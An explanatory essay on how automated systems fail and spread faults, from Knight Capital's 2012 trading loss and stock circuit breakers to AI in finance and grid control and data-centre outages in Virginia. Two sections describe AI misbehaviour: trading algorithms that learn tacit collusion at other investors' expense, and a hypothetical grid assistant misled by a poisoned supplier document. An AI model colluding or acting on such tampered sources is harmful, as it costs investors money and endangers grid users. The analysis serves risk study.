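The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software. Its trades for customers and for itself made up about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. This was a settled order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

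The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

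In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function they intended to delete. From 27 July technicians installed the new version on a few of the eight servers at a time. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. Installing the software in stages could not reveal the fault, because the new service did not start until 1 August.

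At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began e-mailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, nobody was responsible for reading them, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had an hour and a half of warnings, unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who had no alarm in 2003.

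When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

The first repair made matters worse. Engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so the switch triggered the old function on those servers too, and they also began sending orders without stopping.

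### Which step took too long

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, although it became final only when the firm closed its positions. If the most Knight could bear to lose was $50 million, it had about five minutes after the market opened to detect the fault, diagnose it, authorise a response and act.

Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, but diagnosing the problem took too long. The positions appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so staff could not tell where the positions came from. The screen they used to monitor the firm's risk did not show its limits, and heavy trading delayed the figures. Knight's technology team searched for the cause while the program stayed connected to the market.

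Knight's staff could have disconnected the system without knowing the cause of the problem. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and the SEC's order criticises the lack of clear guidance for the technicians. It was therefore unclear who had the authority to stop trading, while each minute of delay cost the firm money.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without that discussion. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account but had not linked it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a linked limit would have taken effect almost at once. It might also have interrupted legitimate business, since the same account held other trades. Knight would have needed a limit high enough for an ordinary busy morning but still far below its capital.

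An SEC rule already required brokers to have such controls, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under it (SEC, 2013). Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### How circuit breakers work today

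The United States had market-wide halts before 2010, but the Flash Crash showed the need to stop sudden moves in individual stocks. Regulators began testing pauses for individual stocks in June 2010. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved price bands for individual stocks and revised the market-wide halts. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the table's thresholds for individual stocks, and the broker Webull's help page *What are Circuit Breakers* gives those for the whole market.

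| What the rule covers | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of large companies, above $3 | 5% above or below the recent average | Five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
| Shares below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | The same |
| Whole market, Level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 15:25 or later |
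| Whole market, Level 2 | 13% | The same |
| Whole market, Level 3 | 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The recent average covers the previous five minutes. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. The single-stock band moves with the average, so a share that declines slowly can lose far more than 5 per cent in a day without a pause. The market-wide thresholds, by contrast, guard against large falls even when they are gradual.

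A pause in one stock applies on every American market, so sellers cannot take their orders to another exchange. The exchange that lists the stock can extend the pause by five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility* from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA says the pause is meant to give buyers and sellers time to assess the situation.

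The pause gives people time to check whether a price reflects news or a faulty program, and gives buyers time to return. On 6 May 2010 the intermediaries took only minutes to reach the limit of what they were willing to hold, while an investor with more money might have needed longer to decide that shares were cheap. The 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues recommends short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, so that buyers and sellers return together instead of racing one another.

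Under today's rules, the 2010 fall in the indices would have crossed the 7 per cent threshold and halted the whole market for 15 minutes, and the price bands would have blocked the most extreme trades. These rules would have helped less with Knight's error. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made up over half the trading, but its orders covered 154 stocks, and a pause in one would not have stopped the program from trading the others. Knight was also buying and selling similar amounts, which may barely move an index, so only a limit inside the firm would have caught the total across all the stocks.

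Exchanges now plan to trade through the night, when fewer buyers are present. New price bands would apply from 21:00 to 4:00, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The SEC approved the bands in 2026. In a letter on the LULD Plan, the agreement that governs the price bands, the exchanges said they expected the new hours and bands to begin on 6 December 2026. In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the plan's operators assessed their own system and found no need to change the daytime bands.

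### The magnet effect

Critics argue that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop, through what economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6 per cent and trading will halt at 7. An investor who needs cash that afternoon may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough investors do the same, their sales push the index to the threshold.

China is the best-known example. From 4 January 2016 its exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5 per cent, and closed for the day if it moved by 7. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator acknowledged that the rule had produced a magnet effect and suspended it from the next day.

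*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows mathematically how this can happen even if nobody panics. In its model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. Borrowing is safe enough while the optimists can sell when prices fall. They cannot sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts before it begins. They do this by selling shares to the pessimists, and the price drops towards what the pessimists think the shares are worth. The prospect of a halt therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and the closer the price gets to the threshold, the more likely it is to reach it.

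The argument is convincing for long halts in a market with many indebted investors. But the model assumes the market would work well without a halt. It leaves out erroneous orders and missing buyers, the problems that led exchanges to introduce circuit breakers, so it can show that halts do harm but not whether their benefits are larger.

China's rule was also unusually likely to produce a rush to sell. After the first halt, a further move of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In the United States, the second threshold is six points below the first and triggers another 15-minute halt rather than a closure. Chinese shares continued to fall for much of January after the rule's withdrawal, so the rule was not the only reason for selling.

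The start of the pandemic seriously tested the American market-wide halts. TD Ameritrade lists halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The S&P 500 did not reach the second threshold on any of those days, so the halts did not set off a run to the next limit like the one in China. Traders may still have rushed to sell before the first threshold, but measuring that would require knowing how prices would have moved on the same days without one.

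### Why a grid cannot pause

An exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes because a trade only changes the record of who owns a share, and the companies themselves keep operating during the halt. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so its operators have no equivalent of a trading halt. They can only disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

An exchange can also cancel mistaken trades and return the money, as American exchanges did after the Flash Crash, but no one can take back electricity that customers have already used or undo the damage to an overloaded transformer.

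Even in a market, halting trading and cancelling trades can harm people. An investor who must pay a debt on the day of a halt may not be able to wait for trading to resume. A trader who in good faith bought a share at a collapsed price and immediately resold it elsewhere may still have to deliver the share after the exchange cancels the purchase. For that reason, exchanges cancel only clearly erroneous trades, and Knight had to bear the loss on most of its own trades.

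## 2023 to 2026: AI enters trading, grid control and network management

The trading programs that failed in 2010 and 2012 followed rules that programmers had written. Banks, grid companies and telephone operators also use AI systems that learn from data, and since 2023 these have included large language models, which can answer questions and draft instructions in ordinary language. Some of these systems only advise people, while others act by themselves. Advice can shorten diagnosis, but a person still has to authorise the response. Automatic action also saves the time needed for authorisation, but it removes the chance for someone to catch a mistake first.

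### What operators have deployed

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of the British firms surveyed already used AI. About 55 per cent of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey covered uses ranging from fraud checks to customer service, so it shows little about how much trading AI controls.

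In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) cite a survey in which the share of American workers using language models rose from 30 to 45 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2025. But they consider it too early to see the effects on markets.

Grid control rooms appear to use less AI than banks do. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with staff of the European grid operators RTE and TenneT, reports that engineers rely heavily on simulations but have few automated assistants. When a line is about to overload, an engineer thinks of a remedy, such as moving production from one power station to another, tests it in a simulation, and tries another if it fails. The industry has proposed an AI assistant that would recommend remedies and learn from the engineers'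 responses.

Engineers need to find a remedy before what Mussi and colleagues call the Last Time To Decide, the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The engineers then have 8 minutes to notice the problem, choose a remedy and approve it. If each simulation takes 3 minutes, they can test only two remedies, so an AI assistant that put the best options first could help them find one that works in time. Even without AI, a battery that responds within a minute would give them 19 minutes instead of 8.

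AI does narrower jobs closer to the equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes typical uses. Some modern controllers run small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Other models check equipment for early signs of wear and alert operators. Companies typically keep language models in their business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the control system.

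Mobile-phone networks have changed their own settings for much longer. In 2008 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, began to standardise functions that let a mast discover its neighbours and adjust its settings without an engineer. For example, a crowded mast can pass some phones to a quieter one nearby. Many of these functions follow fixed rules, so a network that reconfigures itself does not necessarily use AI. The TM Forum, an industry association, ranks networks from level 0 (run by hand) to level 5 (fully autonomous), but its scale also measures automation in general, not just AI.

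Automatic changes in a telephone network save time when the fault is local. If a mast fails, its neighbours can extend their coverage before an engineer has read the alarm. But automatic changes can also interfere with each other. If two masts each try to relieve their own congestion, they may pass the same phones back and forth. Engineers prevent this by making a mast wait or requiring a clear difference in load before it acts. A wrong setting at one mast disrupts calls in one neighbourhood, but a wrong setting in the network's shared core could disconnect millions of people, as happened at Rogers in 2022.

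### When firms share a model

If many firms rely on the same model, data or supplier, they may all make the same mistake at once. This is a common-mode failure, and economists call the shared reliance that allows it monoculture. Hansen and Lee (2026) list several official warnings in a revised version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system, warned about monoculture in 2024, and the Bank of England warned about market concentration in 2025. According to the International Monetary Fund, herding, in which investors follow the crowd, was among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets.

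A simple calculation shows why similar decisions are dangerous even if no single firm becomes more reckless. Suppose there are 100 funds, and each has a 10 per cent chance of selling its shares on a given day. On average ten funds sell. The number varies from day to day with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two funds' decisions.

If the funds decide independently, the correlation ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, so more than 20 funds very rarely sell on the same day. If ρ is 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 14. If all the funds follow one model with the same data, ρ is 1, and either every fund sells or none does. Each fund still sells on one day in ten, so a supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would see no change.

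Using different suppliers reduces this correlation but may not remove it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that different models can still behave alike if they interact in the same environment and defer more to one another under stress. It proposes designing the rules of interaction so that stress does not increase this deference, or dividing the models into groups that operate in separate environments. Dividing them would be difficult in a stock market, where every trader watches the same prices.

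*Ex Machina* models a mutual fund whose AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money. In the model, the likelihood and severity of financial distress depend partly on how each type of AI turns information into a decision. A regulator would therefore need to know which AI systems firms use, as well as how many firms use AI.

### How AI could speed up a financial crisis

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that shared data and fast decisions could make a financial crisis quicker and more severe. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, they use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *AI and Financial Stability*, Danielsson (2025) describes a bank's basic choice after a shock as "run or stay". Running means selling assets or withdrawing money from other institutions, and staying means keeping them in place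 or even buying while prices are low.

Suppose a bank can sell an asset today for $95. If it waits and most other banks also wait, the asset will be worth $100, but if most of them sell, it will be worth only $60. If the bank puts the chance that most will sell at p, waiting is worth 100 − 40p dollars on average, so selling is better once p rises above 12.5 per cent. A small change in the bank's estimate can therefore change its decision, and once most banks sell, the price falls as they feared.

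Human traders would reach that threshold at different times, because they have different information and judge it differently. AI systems that learned from similar data and receive the same news might reach it at almost the same time. For the same reason, they can also calm a market. If a shock is small and every system estimates the chance of a run at 5 per cent, they all stay in the market. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* describes how such decisions would stop prices from falling further before a crisis became serious.

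The danger is greatest when a shock is large enough to threaten banks with failure. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* warns that in such cases, stress that once took days or weeks to develop could take minutes or hours. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and the central bank needs 12 hours to approve an emergency loan. If customers withdraw $2 billion a day, the cash lasts 120 hours, which leaves a time margin of 108 hours. If they withdraw $2 billion an hour, the bank runs out of cash after 5 hours, 7 hours before the loan can be approved.

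AI can also start a bank run by making a false report convincing. Danielsson (2026) warns in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that a fake recording or video about a failing bank can spread around the world in seconds. Customers may start withdrawing money before anyone knows whether the story is true. Danielsson also notes that companies contain most cyber attacks, which rarely threaten the financial system as a whole.

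Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that financial authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to the banks' systems and prepare emergency facilities that work automatically. An automatic loan would remove the 12-hour approval in the example. But the central bank would have to decide in advance who qualifies, and a bank that could count on the loan might take more risks.

There is a strong argument that faster trading leaves authorities less time to respond, since they cannot approve a loan faster than their procedures allow. It is less certain whether AI systems would all sell at the same time, which depends on how many firms let AI trade without approval and how the systems behave when others start to sell.

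### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee tested part of this question by repeating an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. They replaced the professionals with 32 simulated traders and averaged the answers of four language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

The traders buy and sell an asset whose price starts at 50. It will be worth 100 if the news is good and nothing if the news is bad. Each trader receives a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

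In one version, everyone knows there has been news. The price already reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own clues. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance of news and adjusts the price slowly. Traders who receive clues know there has been news, so they can sometimes earn more by following the crowd.

Hansen and Lee counted a decision as rational if the trader would buy on a good clue and sell on a bad one, and as herding if the trader would follow the majority whatever the clue.

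| Version and traders | Rational | With the crowd | Against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| News certain, professionals | 45.7% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| News certain, language models | 61.0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| News uncertain, professionals | 50.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| News uncertain, language models | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| News uncertain, models with guidance on profit | 18.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |

The unguided language models never followed the crowd, but the professionals did so in only about one decision in twenty. The models' average also combines very different results. When news was certain, Llama 3 made rational decisions 98 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so less than 40 per cent of the time, below the professionals' rate.

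The models avoided following other traders partly because they failed to learn from those traders' decisions. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 used only the accuracy of the clue to value the asset at 70 after a good clue and 30 after a bad one, so it chose to buy after the good clue and sell after the bad one.

The earlier trades contained much stronger evidence. If every trader followed a clue that was right 70 per cent of the time, each purchase would multiply the odds of good news by 7/3, and each sale would divide them by the same amount. Four purchases and one sale would raise the odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. A bad clue would reduce them to about 5.4 to 1, and the asset would still be worth about 84. Hansen and Lee calculate 83, because some trades in the experiment may contain no information. Buying at 62 was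 therefore better even after a bad clue.

When the researchers added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models followed the crowd in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. This weakens the reassuring result considerably, because a trading firm has good reason to give its system such guidance. Following the crowd for good reasons can help prices reflect information sooner, but it can also cause many sales at once and make prices overshoot.

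The models were also sensitive to wording. They made rational decisions 99 per cent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, the rate fell to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news. If many firms used the same model, an unusual data label could cause them all to make this mistake at once.

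The experiment does not settle how dangerous monoculture is, because each trader received a separate clue. Traders who follow their own clues will often disagree, but if they share one data feed, they will trade alike without imitating each other. Hansen and Lee do not claim to model a realistic market, and they caution that later AI systems may behave differently from the four they tested.

Results from other simulated markets are mixed. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues in which language models tended to price assets near their fundamental value, the value of the income they are likely to produce. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that such stable results may reflect too little variety among the AI traders, and uses a market with six traders and fifty rounds to study how different models react to each other. In the all-AI market in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), trades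 followed the traders' stated expectations more closely than people's trades do. If a whole group became pessimistic, fewer AI traders than people would hesitate before selling. The researchers could also steady the market by changing the traders' instructions, and suggest that regulators might require such instructions as a safeguard.

### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

AI traders may also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders have private information about an asset. A trader who places a large order moves the price and reveals some of that information. If all of them place small orders, they can earn more together than they would by competing, but each could gain by placing a larger order than the others.

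Dou and colleagues replaced these traders with reinforcement-learning programs, which try actions and repeat the profitable ones. The programs learned to keep their orders small and earned more than they would have by competing, although they did not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers identify two ways this happens.

The programs can learn to punish each other. They trade cautiously while the price behaves as expected, but if it moves as though somebody has placed a large order, they trade aggressively, which reduces everyone's profit. This strategy works when there is little random trading, because the price then reliably shows what the others have done. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

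In other conditions, the programs stop competing because they learn too much from bad luck. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, identifies the learning method as Q-learning, in which the program keeps an estimate of how well each action pays. Leaving out expected future profits, it updates the estimate as follows:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

Suppose α is 0.1 and the program estimates a profit of 10 from either a small or a large order. Large orders actually earn 12 on average, but the first one happens to lose 30. The estimate for large orders falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6. If the program now always chooses the order with the higher estimate, it will never place another large one, so it will never correct that estimate. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, because the program discards a good strategy too early.

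Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. The objection is reasonable as a matter of language, and perhaps of law, but other investors still lose money and prices still become less informative.

The simulations show that separate programs can come to act alike without exchanging messages, which would make the cause difficult for a supervisor to find. They concern profits rather than crashes, so they don't show that AI makes a financial crisis more likely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores the same possibility in an electricity market. In its scenario, AI agents trading energy follow each other or tacitly collude, which could affect the grid as well as prices. The paper uses the scenario to identify risks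 and does not measure how likely it is.

### A corrupted document in the control room

A single AI adviser can also spread an error. In a hypothetical scenario by Australian researchers at CSIRO, a grid operator's assistant relies on a corrupted source. The scenario is useful because each step looks reasonable to the person taking it.

Suppose an attacker changes a supplier's notice to give a power line's limit as 650 megawatts instead of 500. During a storm, an engineer asks the assistant how to relieve another line. The assistant recommends a switching action that puts 600 megawatts on the first line. This looks safe under the false limit and seems to follow the usual procedure, so the tired engineer accepts it. The line overheats and disconnects, and its load moves to neighbouring lines.

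Other programs may use the same notice. If the engineer checks the recommendation with a planning tool that also reads the false limit, the tool will confirm it. The two answers will look independent, though both rely on the same false limit. After the line disconnects, that error can also delay the diagnosis, and the company and its AI supplier may disagree about who has to correct the limit.

Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to explain five dimensions of risk. They argue that an analyst using a list of attack types would label the event as a poisoned document or a deceived operator but miss how these problems reinforce each other.

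| Dimension | In the example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI helps the attacker write a convincing false notice | Use AI to look for attacks as well |
| Infiltration pathways | The notice enters through a trusted supplier's documents | Check the origin of each document |
| Cross-system propagation | Other tools reuse the false limit and neighbouring lines take the load | Map which systems share data |
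| Control authority | The engineer approves the action but has no time to judge it | Limit what the assistant can recommend or do |
| Response capacity | Nobody has a procedure for a faulty AI adviser | Practise working without it |

The dimensions do not follow a fixed sequence. A company with too few trained staff has a weak response capacity from the start and is also more likely to miss a false document. Staff may add another route for false information by using AI tools the company has not approved, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. An engineer who pastes a fault report into a public chatbot may get a useful answer, but the company has no record of the advice and cannot check where it came from.

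The framework helps find missing protections but does not give the probability of such an event. In this example, measuring the line's temperature might have prevented the failure without any advance in AI security, because the measurement does not depend on the document.

### Experiments on people and automatic advice

The engineer's mistake resembles those psychologists have observed in experiments. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that the computer did not flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

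*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries were given advice while identifying objects in a national security setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators overconfident, although most participants were members of the public rather than experienced control-room staff.

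People also need time to take over from automation. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 people in a driving simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. An average would hide the slowest drivers, who matter most if the car needs help within ten seconds. A grid engineer has a different task and often more time, but must also work out what is happening before acting.

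These experiments suggest that a company probably can't make an AI system safe just by asking a person to approve its recommendations. The person also needs information from another source and enough time to use it. If an assistant saves an engineer 5 minutes of diagnosis but its recommendation takes 7 minutes to check properly, the company must either respond more slowly or let some recommendations through without a full check.

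### Safeguards for AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and its partners, agencies from seven countries in all, published guidance saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also tell operators to ask whether an established tool would do the job before they add AI.

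The agencies urge caution with AI systems that directly control equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They say a person should be able to intervene when AI changes the control instructions, and equipment should have limits that trigger a return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also warn that letting AI make decisions can couple actions more tightly, which increases the risk of cascading failure. Perrow had the same concern about tightly coupled systems, and the agencies apply it to software that companies can still choose not to install.

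Where possible, the control system should send data to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back. In a power station, for instance, sensors could send temperature readings to a model that predicts when a generator will need repair. An attacker who took over the model could produce false advice but could not use that connection to switch off the generator. Operators should also test the model away from working equipment and keep records of its inputs and recommendations.

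AI could also give people far more time to act by predicting when equipment will need repair. The agencies describe a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure and a 25 per cent reduction in downtime. With a month's notice, engineers could order a part, test it and choose a quiet day for the repair. If the prediction were wrong, they might replace a part too early, which costs money but rarely endangers anyone.

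Too many false alarms would waste that time. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day, one of which shows a real fault. If it detects 99 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal readings, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. Operators would soon learn to ignore its alarms. The guidance therefore tells companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults rather than rely on a single accuracy figure.

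The agencies also want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check AI advice against other sensors or what they see and hear themselves. They advise buyers to insist that suppliers disclose AI features and let operators switch them off. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each company to decide how much delay it can accept for human approval, which depends on how fast its equipment can fail.

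The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects that by 2028 an AI system with wrong settings will shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country. Its announcement gives no probability or method and does not specify how large or long a shutdown must be to count, so it should carry little weight as a forecast. Gartner also states that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, which is hard to reconcile with the limited use of automated assistants that Mussi and colleagues found in control rooms.

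Gartner's account of how AI could cause a failure is more credible than the date it predicts. A model could mistake a change in demand for instability and disconnect customers unnecessarily, much as AWS's automatic health checks removed working equipment in 2025. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, tests on a detailed simulation of the system and a way to reverse changes. An override works only if operators recognise the mistake in time and can run the equipment without the AI system. Grid operators would also need to know which customers they could safely reconnect before restoring power.

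## 2024 to 2026: Grids with seconds to react, and the data centres that draw on them

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so power stations must produce as much power as customers use at every moment. Large data centres, including those that train and run AI models, can upset this balance by disconnecting at the same time. This happened in Northern Virginia in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the grid stayed up each time. On 28 April 2025, a rise in voltage unrelated to AI blacked out Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds.

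### How fast the frequency drifts

In most power stations a heavy rotor turns in step with the grid's alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines at first supply the same power as before, so the surplus energy speeds up the rotors and the frequency rises. If a power station fails, the remaining rotors give up some of their energy and slow down, and the frequency falls. Engineers call the rotors' resistance to such changes inertia. It slows the change in frequency while automatic controls adjust the turbines to restore the balance between supply and demand.

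The frequency starts to change at this rate:

Rate = f0 × ΔP / (2E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between supply and demand, and E is the energy stored in all the rotors. The 2 appears because stored energy grows with the square of speed, so a 2 per cent increase in energy raises speed by only about 1 per cent.

Suppose the rotors on a 50 Hz grid store 23,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and 500 megawatts of demand suddenly disappears. The frequency starts rising by 50 × 500 / (2 × 23,000), or about 0.54 Hz per second, before any control acts. If power stations disconnect at 51 Hz to protect themselves, the controls have less than two seconds to respond, which is too little time for a person to decide what to do. With twice the stored energy, the controls would have almost four seconds.

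Losing 1,500 megawatts of demand would push the same grid's frequency up by 1.6 Hz per second. A grid that covers half a continent has far more rotors to resist such a change, which is one reason the events in Virginia did not end in a blackout.

### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line, then tries to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, so the short circuit kept returning as the equipment made three attempts from each end of the line. NERC found that the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during these short circuits.

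Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips with backup supplies that take over at once. Battery supplies usually return to the grid automatically when the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these back by hand. Some data centres also count the dips, typically moving the whole site to backup power after three in one minute and keeping it there until someone reconnects it.

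When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, and the utility had disconnected none of it. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither rise endangered the grid, but its operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

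This was a common-mode failure, because many data centres responded to the same dips under similar rules, even though they did not depend on each other. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation by a NERC engineer, calls the setting "3 strikes you're out".

Varied settings would have spread out the loss. Suppose that evening's dips had hit 50 data centres of 30 megawatts each. If all of them were set to disconnect after three dips in a minute, the grid would lose 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. If ten were set to disconnect after three dips, ten after four, and so on up to seven, the third dip would remove 300 megawatts and the fourth another 300 about five seconds later. The other 30 sites would stay connected, because there were never more than four dips in a minute that evening.

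The utility could also have changed the timing of its automatic reconnection, which NERC advises grid companies to set with sensitive customers in mind. Longer gaps between attempts would keep the dips below the data centres' limit, but would also keep a line with only a passing fault out of service longer.

### July 2026: a second wave

The drop of about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026 was the largest PJM had ever experienced, and two and a half times the size of the losses in July 2024 and February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. The protection system worked correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. With less power flowing through the grid, its voltage rose, and the high voltage drove away another 1,099 megawatts. (The two waves add up to more than PJM's total, which is approximate.)

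This event is more worrying than the one in 2024 because it had a second wave. The data centres responded similarly to the line fault, which was a common-mode failure, and that failure then set off a cascade. The cascade stopped after two waves, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

People far from Virginia may have noticed the disturbance. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, in the newsletter The Energy News Beat, describes lights flickering from Chicago to Miami and credits the observation to a company that monitors household sockets. Protos (2026), an online news outlet, lists the Virginia data centres among the year's American infrastructure failures. PJM documents that the data centres failed to stay on the grid, but does not report that any bank, website or telephone service hosted in them stopped working.

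Switching to backup power keeps a data centre's computers running, so its owner sees the switch as a success. Power Magazine suggests that this is why the industry took so long to treat it as a problem. The grid's other users bear the risk, so owners have little reason to change their settings unless someone requires it.

### From advice to enforceable rules

NERC began in September 2025 with an alert recommending how utilities should study and connect large users. The replies showed that most utilities lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), a draft of a stronger warning, notes that planning studies had failed to predict the losses of demand.

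NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, sets out seven actions. Grid planners should collect each data centre's protection settings, simulate how it responds to faults, and look for where a sudden loss of demand would make the grid unstable. Grid companies should test a new site with its computers running, if possible at voltages 10 per cent above and below normal, and install recorders to capture its behaviour during disturbances. Control rooms should have a direct line to the site's operators. A company that converts a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training centre should expect a new review, since the site may then behave differently.

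Utilities had to reply by 3 August but faced no penalty for doing nothing. On the form, they could choose a planned date for each change, from 2026 to "Beyond 2028". The alert went to grid companies, but the settings belong to the data centres, which had no duties under NERC's standards. NERC has proposed to register data centres of 20 megawatts or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or above, which would let it regulate them directly.

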